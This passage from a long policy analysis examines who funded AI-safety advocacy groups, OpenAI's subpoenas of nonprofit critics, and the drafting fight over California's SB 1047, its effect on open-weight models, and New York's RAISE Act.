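The licensing plan in Bordelon's article that most resembles the later proposals came from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. On 19 April 2023, almost a month before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wanted licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, wording similar to Gladstone's. He said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

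Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that April to study AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants. He also recommended licensing to Congress, and in September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. RAND replied that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that Alstott had wanted privacy only because his draft was unfinished.

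The timing is weak evidence that the money changed anyone's mind, though it looks bad. Matheny had previously founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy gave the center $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It was therefore funding someone it had trusted for years, and a donor has little need to control people it chose because it already liked their judgment.

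The same funding history also raises a serious concern that the advocates think alike. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money. It also gave several grants to the Center for a New American Security, including one in 2020 for work by Paul Scharre, who later supported licensing advanced AI. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* found that most of the new groups had links to effective altruism, although the founder of one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was paying for it himself. Raji told Politico that people in this network were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they were much better coordinated than her own allies.

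In November 2024, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was so uncertain about AI risk that most of its money in the field had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, with less going to campaigns for particular policies. Open Philanthropy similarly wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it often could not tell whether reaching a given policy goal would help or harm society in the long run. It did pay for some advocacy, and a list of its grants includes $3 million for the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes "AI-related issue promotion".

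This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy was dictating bills. It doesn't resolve Raji's criticism, because a donor that trains the experts and pays for the research influences who is available when a senator wants advice. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has accepted part of the criticism and says policy groups need a wider range of donors, since the source of a group's money affects its positioning and influence.

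### Who paid Gladstone and CAIP

Nobody has shown that any of this money paid for Gladstone's report or CAIP's bill. Gladstone had its State Department contract and, by Mowshowitz's account, no money from effective altruism. If any funder influenced its conclusions, it was most likely the department's nonproliferation bureau, whose vocabulary the report shares. But the department invited open bids and then declined to adopt the result, so it is very unlikely that an official was trying to buy a conclusion.

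The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) belonged to the effective altruism movement. Its director, Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years. When CAIP launched in 2023, it said its initial funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a programme for quick grants. Lightspeed's main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), through which Tallinn gives much of his money, reported that Lightspeed had recommended $9.62 million in grants that year. It listed many recipients by the name of a person or project and none as CAIP, so the size of CAIP's grant is unclear.

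A later grant is better documented. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) records that Tallinn's advisers recommended $288,000 for CAIP in the second half of 2024. Twelve advisers, working on three panels, estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn then specified how much he wanted to defer to each adviser and could adjust the results. The main panel recommended $185,000 for CAIP, a "Freedom" panel recommended $64,000 and a "Fairness" panel recommended nothing. An average of all the advisers' estimates added $39,000. Mowshowitz, who had defended most of CAIP's bill that spring, was one of the three people on the Freedom panel.

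This grant was for general support, so CAIP could decide how to use it. The advisers recommended it months after CAIP published its bill. It would have covered only about two months of CAIP's costs in 2025, when Green-Lowe said the group needed $133,000 a month.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said on its website that it depended mainly on individual donors and withheld their names to protect their privacy. Several of them, it said, had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It also said it took no money from companies that build AI software or hardware, a rule that excluded OpenAI and Nvidia but not people who owned shares in them.

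### Whether Open Philanthropy funded CAIP

There is no sign that Open Philanthropy funded CAIP. CAIP did not mention it in either of its statements about its funding, and in 2025 Green-Lowe listed it among the funders he had approached without success.

The impression that Open Philanthropy had paid for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) probably comes from a second Politico story, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, published in early 2024. Bordelon reported that CAIP and the similarly named Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. He wrote that "the groups" drew money from organisations like Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, but didn't specify which donors funded which group. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. By October 2023 it was ending that support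 with a final grant of about $1.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*.

Open Philanthropy has an indirect connection to the advocacy. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records $2.96 million for Lightcone, the organisation that ran Lightspeed Grants. Most of the money was for LessWrong, an online forum, and for exploring new projects, and $370,000 was a parting grant for Lightcone's other work. The money may have helped to keep Lightcone open while it gave away mainly Tallinn's money, but that is much less direct than funding advocacy for a bill. CAIP's anonymous donors are a more important gap in the record, because nobody outside CAIP can say what they owned.

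| Group | Known funders | Sum | Position on licensing or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone | State Department | $250,000 | License powerful models and consider a ban on publishing their weights |
| CAIP | Unnamed individuals; Lightspeed Grants (mainly Tallinn) | Unclear | Permits for high-concern systems, including one to hold the weights |
| CAIP | Tallinn, late 2024 | $288,000 | As above |
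| Horizon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $2.9 million for the 2022 fellows, $11.8 million in 2023 | Takes none |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $15.5 million in 2023 | Its chief executive and a senior scientist favoured licensing |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $97 million by 2021 | Says it chooses its own recommendations |
| Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm | Open Philanthropy; Tallinn | At least $7.1 million; $2.8 million in 2024 | Organised a 2023 letter on the risk of extinction |

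### Money and motive

Tallinn also had a stake in a lab, and this is the clearest case of an undisclosed interest behind either proposal. A commenter under Green-Lowe's appeal for funds described him as an early investor in Anthropic who had nevertheless funded groups that wanted to slow AI down. CAIP introduced him on its website only as a former Skype engineer. It should have mentioned the investment, since a reader who saw that CAIP refused money from AI companies might have assumed its donors had no interest in them either.

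But the permits and liability rules CAIP proposed would have burdened Anthropic too, so an investor who cared only about his Anthropic shares would have had better uses for his money. Tallinn could in theory have expected the rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors even more, but it is simpler to suppose that he was worried about AI, which would explain both the grants and his investment in a lab that emphasised safety.

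Critics had used donors' investments in AI companies to explain their support for licensing, but the same commenter drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter suggested that large funders who own shares in these companies, or have friends who do, might avoid paying for anything that would slow the companies down, so more effective groups would find it harder to raise money. The commenter wasn't confident that this had happened to CAIP. A donor's shares are a weak explanation for a grant or a refusal if they can explain either one, so further evidence is needed to choose between the two accounts.

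The evidence suggests that donors did not control CAIP's proposals. When it launched in 2023, CAIP said it wanted licensing, strict liability and emergency powers to shut down AI development, and its 2024 bill contained all three. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors in 2024 had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Donors who decide that quickly are probably backing a plan they already like rather than shaping the bill.

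Donors still had power over how long CAIP lasted. Its income fell by more than half in 2025, and it closed that year. Green-Lowe had asked at least eight funders for help. He said none gave him specific criticisms of CAIP's work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. So donors did influence which proposals Congress heard, but in this case their choices removed one of the strictest.

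Politico's coverage may have contributed. Another commenter, who worked in government relations, thought that critics, by linking advocacy groups to their funders, had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The commenter did not know whether this had affected CAIP's donors. Green-Lowe believed that journalists had become less interested in the movement's money and more interested in its proposals.

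### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI used the courts to try to find out who was funding its critics. It suspected that Musk or other competitors were behind several small nonprofits that had opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. The Decoder described the suspected link to Musk as unsubstantiated, and the groups denied it.

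*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for Encode and one for himself. In October, Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation in a widely shared post. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, had received a nearly identical demand covering his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One, the San Francisco Foundation, said it had criticised OpenAI because of the foundation's own focus on philanthropy.

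Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI was entitled to look for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said that having a sheriff deliver the papers was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

It is reasonable to ask who funds a group that has joined a legal dispute, but asking for its messages to journalists and lawmakers goes much further, and a small nonprofit may have to spend a large part of its budget on lawyers to answer. Public records already contained some of what OpenAI wanted to know. In 2024, Tallinn's advisers recommended $50,000 for Encode, then called Encode Justice, and $31,000 for The Midas Project. Because Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI could have called that a tie to a competitor, but the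 sums are small and don't link either group to Musk.

### Scrutiny of donors in 2025 and 2026

Horizon drew criticism again in 2025, when the Washington Examiner reported that some of its fellows had worked on controls on chip exports to China, a policy many effective altruists support. That August, Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

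Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows do. Nine of the fellows it had placed in congressional offices had worked for Republicans and six for Democrats. The Examiner's source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and that a few had published essays against its more apocalyptic claims. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, argues for such programmes on the grounds that fewer than 1 percent of people with new AI doctorates go into government, which pays much less than industry. Founders Pledge based its praise partly on interviews with fellows, who had reason to favour the programme.

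In 2026 industry allies accused philanthropists of fear-mongering, a charge that David Sacks, the White House adviser, had earlier made against Anthropic. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quoted a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report, which claimed that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. These totals are hard to interpret without a breakdown, because Coefficient Giving also funds unrelated work in areas such as air quality and housing.

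In the same article, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI accused the network of "pushing AI doomerism" and not caring whether America fell behind. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that his own group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, and does not have to disclose its donors.

Reporters also looked at who funded online videos. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects in about a year to produce AI safety content, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some explained how quickly AI was improving or showed existing systems behaving in unexpected ways, rather than focusing on catastrophe.

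The strongest case for a hidden interest in 2026 involves Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $20 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by June, with nothing further from Anthropic, so other donors had supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. As a nonprofit, the group does not have to disclose their names, and it has passed at least $5.5 million on to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called this ironic for an organisation that wants AI companies to be more open. Voters could take Anthropic's interest into account because its gift was public, but they could not do so for the anonymous donors, some of whom might also own shares in AI companies.

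## The fight over California's SB 1047

Opponents called California's SB 1047 a de facto ban on open-source AI, although it did not outlaw publishing weights or require a permit, and it covered only very expensive models. It came much closer to becoming law than the two federal proposals. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024. In late August, the Assembly approved the final version 48–16 and the Senate approved it 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

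Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February, before either Gladstone or CAIP had released its plan. The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, if the computing cost more than $100 million. Wiener said no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP by July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B would have faced no duties under SB 1047, though it would probably have needed four permits under CAIP's bill.

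The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it. The developer of a covered model had four main duties:

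1. Before training, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish it with sensitive details removed.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this.
3. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
4. Afterwards, it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

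The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

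### Why open-source developers saw a ban

An earlier draft, dated 16 April, gave open-source developers good reason to worry. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, that could mean anyone's computer, which would have created the same obstacle as the shutdown criterion in CAIP's bill.

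The draft included a limited duty exemption. A developer could claim it by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The developer had to account for changes others might make to the model after release. A model also qualified if it was no more capable than one that already had the exemption.

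Open developers needed the exemption, while closed developers could manage without it because they could shut down their own servers. But the exemption was hard for open developers to get because they had to account for later changes to the model. If a model knew how to make a dangerous virus but refused to explain it, its developer could not honestly rule out the hazard, since users can cheaply train away the refusals.

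Liability made the problem worse. Developers without the exemption had to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from turning the model into a derivative that caused a critical harm. The draft counted any modified copy as a derivative, no matter how much someone had retrained it. If a company published a model and a terrorist group spent millions retraining it on virology data, the state could have argued that the company's safeguards were too weak.

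For the most capable covered models, then, "de facto ban" was a fair criticism of the April draft. Some related complaints were weaker because the exemption was optional. A developer could train a model under the other rules, test it and then claim the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless said developers were in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to test a model to claim the exemption but could not train it until they had claimed it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) made a similar mistake in June when it said the exemption would require developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models.

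### How the amendments answered them

Wiener and the Assembly rewrote these provisions over the summer.

| Provision | April draft | Assembly committee's version, June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP, or of similar ability | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | All copies held by "a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
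| Fine-tuning that makes someone else the responsible developer | No amount | 3×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The $100 million condition weakened the bill over time. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, cited rough estimates that 10^26 FLOP cost between $70 million and $110 million. At the lower price, a developer could use about 1.4×10^26 FLOP before the bill applied, and more as computing became cheaper. He regretted this change but welcomed the limit on responsibility for fine-tuned models, which he had suggested.

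The Assembly committee removed the limited duty exemption. Critics had attacked it for months, but Mowshowitz thought it did an excellent job of sparing developers whose models were behind the most advanced ones. Open developers might have benefited from it more than anyone.

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz argued over the shutdown rule for much of the summer. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July that the rule applied only to models within the developer's control, which he said had always been his intention. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill's text set this limit only for derivatives, not for "covered models".

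The firm had read the clause correctly. The shutdown rule covered only those derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it set no such limit for covered models. The omission probably made little difference, because the bill also defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy of the weights on a stranger's computer was already outside the rule. The final text applied the same limit to covered models.

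Supporters had mostly resolved the shutdown problem by June, but in a way that somewhat undermined the bill's purpose. Mowshowitz pointed out that the state was exempting open models from a safety measure precisely because they could not comply with it.

### The problem that remained

The final bill still made the original developer partly responsible for what other people did with its weights. The duty to take reasonable care covered the model and its derivatives, including copies the developer did not control, which the shutdown rule excluded. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered risks from its derivatives.

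Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for it only after using at least 3×10^25 FLOP. That much computing would have cost $21 million to $33 million at the prices Mowshowitz cited, so the $10 million minimum added in August would have had no effect at first. It would have mattered if computing became much cheaper or if officials later lowered the FLOP threshold.

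Removing a model's safeguards takes far less data than training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first number is 65 million times the second. The committee strongly supported the bill but said it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the bill's threshold. It proposed letting officials adjust the threshold from 2027, but this would not have helped much if 100 examples were enough to remove the safeguards.

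The last amendments made developers' duty easier to meet. "Reasonable care" does not require them to foresee everything. The bill also excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for one of the sponsors, explained that a developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's help. This rule comes close to writing the marginal-risk test into law.

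A drafting problem could also have helped open developers. The final definition of a derivative mentioned fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it seems to exclude a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $100. This was probably a mistake, since the sponsors meant the original developer to remain responsible for copies fine-tuned for less, but a defence lawyer would surely have raised it.

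If courts had read the bill as its sponsors did, it would have had little effect on an open model that was large but harmless. But it would have been a de facto ban on openly releasing a model that could give a terrorist substantial new help with a biological weapon. A closed developer could have added filters to such a model and sold access, while an open developer had no comparable remedy. The same difference would exist under the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed two years later.

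That ban would have been much narrower than the one in CAIP's bill, where an open release would have failed several criteria simply because it was open. SB 1047 would have barred a release only for dangers that came from what the model could do. The developer would have made the first judgement, with the attorney general and the courts reviewing it later. In June the Assembly committee had proposed a rule closer to a permit. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final bill required yearly audits instead.

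### Who opposed it

The bill's opponents had little in common. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) listed OpenAI, Meta, prominent AI researchers and members of Congress among them. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) added Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Andrew Ng opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

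Meta had an obvious reason to oppose SB 1047, since it wanted to keep publishing large models. OpenAI and Google had no such reason, so their opposition is evidence against the theory that the big labs were using safety rules to eliminate open models. They may have disliked the bill's audits and liability more than they valued protection from open competitors.

Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. It asked for amendments, and Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable" ones, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. He did not accept all of them, but IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that the changes were enough to win the company's "cautious favor". The August amendments removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to cases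 of actual harm or imminent danger. The changes that followed Anthropic's suggestions therefore left the regulator weaker, which would be odd if the company was trying to capture it.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the best short case against the bill on open-source grounds. Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener on 7 August that small companies have access to advanced models because bigger ones publish them. If the original developer were liable for misuse by others, she argued, the "natural response" would be to stop publishing. She also cited the NTIA's report, published a week earlier. She and seven other House Democrats from California later asked Newsom to veto the bill.

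Lofgren also claimed that developers would have to be able to turn off their models at any time, so no entrepreneur would dare to build on one. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) corrected her, saying that this duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. He did not directly answer her point about liability, and neither did *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats by Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice. Gandhi stressed that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility, but that did not cover the cheap modifications that worried open developers most.

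The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* granted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. To meet that objection, legislators would have had to drop the idea of testing models before release.

### False claims about the bill

Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, because the drafts punished perjury, which requires knowingly lying. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law, but said officers would still be afraid to swear to uncertain predictions, such as the size of a future catastrophe. That was a reasonable worry, and the August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

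Andreessen Horowitz made several mistakes of its own in arguing that the bill would cover start-ups:

- It said that even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model.
- It said that three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had passed the 3×10^25 threshold. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the firm had compared it with the computing used to train those three models from scratch.
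- It said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill placed duties on developers, and a person who fine-tuned a model below the threshold was not one.

In Reason, Chilson presented SB 1047 as a milder-sounding relative of the RAAIA and claimed that the Frontier Model Division could block a research proposal "entirely". In the April draft, the division could review companies' certifications, advise the attorney general and issue guidance, which could add general criteria for safety plans. The division did not approve or reject individual projects.

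Wiener, too, misdescribed the bill, making its liability rules sound narrower than they were, though he was right that it required no permission from the government. In his July letter he said the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to test a model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe then followed. The drafts also allowed lawsuits over imminent threats, and Calvin's overview shows that until the August amendments the state could seek civil penalties even if no harm had occurred.

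### Whether the federal proposals shaped the reaction

People who had recently read about Gladstone and CAIP may have seen their ideas in SB 1047. The best evidence of this is Chilson's mistaken description of an agency that could block individual projects, which fits the RAAIA's regulator far better than California's.

Neither Lofgren's letter nor Andreessen Horowitz's mentions the federal proposals. Both base their objections on the California bill, and the shutdown rule in its April draft was alarming enough on its own. The federal proposals probably deepened some readers' suspicion, but they didn't create the objection. Old drafts seem to have caused more confusion. Lofgren was still warning about kill switches two months after the first amendments on shutdown, and she said that companies would have to follow government testing guidance, a duty that was in the April text but not in later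 ones. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) still described the bill as requiring shutdown capabilities built into models, although the Assembly committee had said that developers could build them into their hardware.

Some critics also tried to prevent similar laws in other states. While SB 1047 was pending, three of them, including the policy analyst Dean Ball and the writer of the newsletter From the New World, announced a draft federal bill in that newsletter. It would have overridden state laws that they considered "de-facto bans on open research and publishing", and they named SB 1047 as an example. States could still have regulated particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or medical tools.

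The draft also dealt with liability, which Wiener's amendments had left open. Courts would have presumed that the person who misused a model was responsible for the harm. The user could have rebutted this by showing that the model had failed, in which case the developer might have shared the blame or taken all of it. This would have protected open developers well, but it would have given victims little if the user was anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. The developer might then have paid nothing, even if it had published the weights knowing they were dangerous.

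### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) explained his veto without mentioning open weights or open source. His first objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would have applied the same strict standards to a large model's basic functions as to its critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

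Newsom rejected some of the objectors' broader arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might well be justified. His first objection, that the bill covered only the largest models, could even have led to a law that open developers liked less, since many of them publish smaller models.

Roll Call reported that Newsom vetoed the bill at the urging of critics including Mozilla and the members of Congress, and the House Democrats' case against it had been partly about open source. The campaign for open weights may therefore have influenced him, but his veto message, which gives only the reasons he chose to publish, does not show that it did.

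Wiener responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to his office. Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li and two others to help the state develop "workable guardrails".

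## The move from permits to transparency requirements

Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed Wiener's much lighter SB 53 a year later. In between, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) rewrote its permit bill to suit Republicans and ran short of money. The laws that California and New York have since adopted mostly require developers to publish information about their safety work, and developers remain free to publish weights. But by the summer of 2026, some advocates and members of Congress wanted stronger controls again, and the federal government had forced two models off the market without any new law.

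### From disclosure to permission

Rules on powerful models differ in how much control they give to anyone besides the developer. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Type of rule | What a developer must do | What this means for someone publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan, describe each new model, report serious incidents | Write the documents, then upload the file |
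| Outside audit | Let independent experts check its work | The same, plus the cost of the auditor, whose criticism does not block the release |
| Safety standard | Release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Judge what strangers might do with altered copies, and perhaps defend that judgement in court |
| Emergency order | Stop when officials find an imminent danger | Stop distributing the model, although existing copies remain |
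| Permission | Wait for approval | Persuade someone in advance that an irreversible release is acceptable |

For open developers, the biggest difference is between an audit and a safety standard. Suppose a company finds that its new model could give a terrorist real help with a virus. Under a disclosure law, the company can report this and still publish the weights. Under an audit law, an outside auditor may also object publicly. A safety standard makes the release illegal, and the company can't solve the problem by adding filters, because users can remove them.

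Audits also vary in what they test. Some auditors check only whether a company kept the promises in its own safety plan, a test that is easy to pass if the company promised little. Others judge whether the plan is good enough.

### CAIP's rewritten bill

CAIP published the Responsible AI Act, or RAIA, on 30 April 2025, a year after the RAAIA. Green-Lowe called it a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The act would have required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to undergo private audits. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked any model whose audit it found unsatisfactory.

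The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still proposed a permit system, listing "permitting based on independent private audits" among the bill's main policies, along with hardware monitoring, liability reform and emergency powers. Private auditors addressed fears of a large new bureaucracy but did little for open developers. Auditors, like officials, would have known that nobody can recall published weights, and the office could have refused a permit even if the auditor was satisfied.

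Other parts of the bill were fairly narrow. Private groups could have sued only after suffering at least $1 billion in tangible damage, which would have protected open developers from most private claims. Chip wholesalers would have had to report their sales only if they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. CAIP may have been responding to Chilson's complaint that the RAAIA would make it a crime to give away a single chip without the right form.

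Green-Lowe attributed the bill's limits to what Congress would tolerate. Congressional aides gave CAIP's staff blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but invited them back to meet more senior people when they talked about mandatory security audits. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better, if anyone could enact and enforce it, but he saw no way for CAIP to help bring one about. In his view, any binding duty on American developers was already at the edge of what Congress would consider.

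He said that CAIP had built relationships with the open-source movement and other groups, and that these conversations had improved its policies by revealing better trade-offs, but he did not credit open-source developers with changing his mind. This suggests that objectors had some influence on CAIP, though probably less than the Republicans it was trying to persuade.

Each year CAIP also wrote an action plan of much smaller proposals that had a better chance of passing. The 2025 plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills written by others, including one that would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. A terrorist who got a dangerous design from an AI model would still need someone to make it, so such checks could reduce the danger from open models without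 restricting their weights.

### Why CAIP closed

In May 2025 Green-Lowe warned that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found more money within 30 days, and it closed later that year. He blamed funders for spending too much on research and too little on advocacy. A former member of CAIP's policy team partly agreed and guessed that 2 or 3 percent of the money spent on AI safety went to direct advocacy, with a wide margin of error. Funders worried that lobbying might turn AI safety into a partisan cause or entrench a bad law, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only the grant.

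The same former employee at first blamed the funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early.

Green-Lowe described some of the same problems, but as obstacles that CAIP had overcome. CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and much of that team left soon after the first professional hires. He wrote all the funding applications himself until October 2024. CAIP reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, four months before he announced that it might close.

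These problems would have hurt any young advocacy group, whatever its position on open weights. The funders' fear of partisanship might have come partly from the 2024 backlash, but that year's election could explain it equally well.

Green-Lowe thought press coverage had shifted from the movement's funding to its proposals, and he credited CAIP's patient work with reporters. He may have been right about CAIP's own coverage, which he put at 46 media appearances, but the press in general soon returned to writing about donors, in 2025 and again in 2026.

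### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

The change from a safety standard to disclosure is clearest in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed a very different final version nine months later.

The June text, archived in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. Deploying a model included letting others modify or copy it, so publishing weights counted as deployment.

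The bill limited a developer's responsibility for what strangers did. Harm done by another person counted only if three things were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

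An open developer could have argued that it had no way to stop a terrorist from retraining its model. The attorney general could have replied that keeping the weights private was a security measure the developer could have taken. It is unclear which argument would have won. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so a cautious company might have chosen not to risk a lawsuit.

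The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, suggests that legislators added this provision because of DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable open model released that January. The rule would have affected few small companies, because the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

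The AI Alliance, an association that represents open-source AI developers, wrote to legislative leaders to oppose the bill. It said the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control, and would end up "effectively blocking the release of frontier open source models" in New York. This prediction was fair for an open model that could help someone kill hundreds of people, but exaggerated for other models, because the bill did not ban releasing a model simply for being open and few models were large enough to be covered. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

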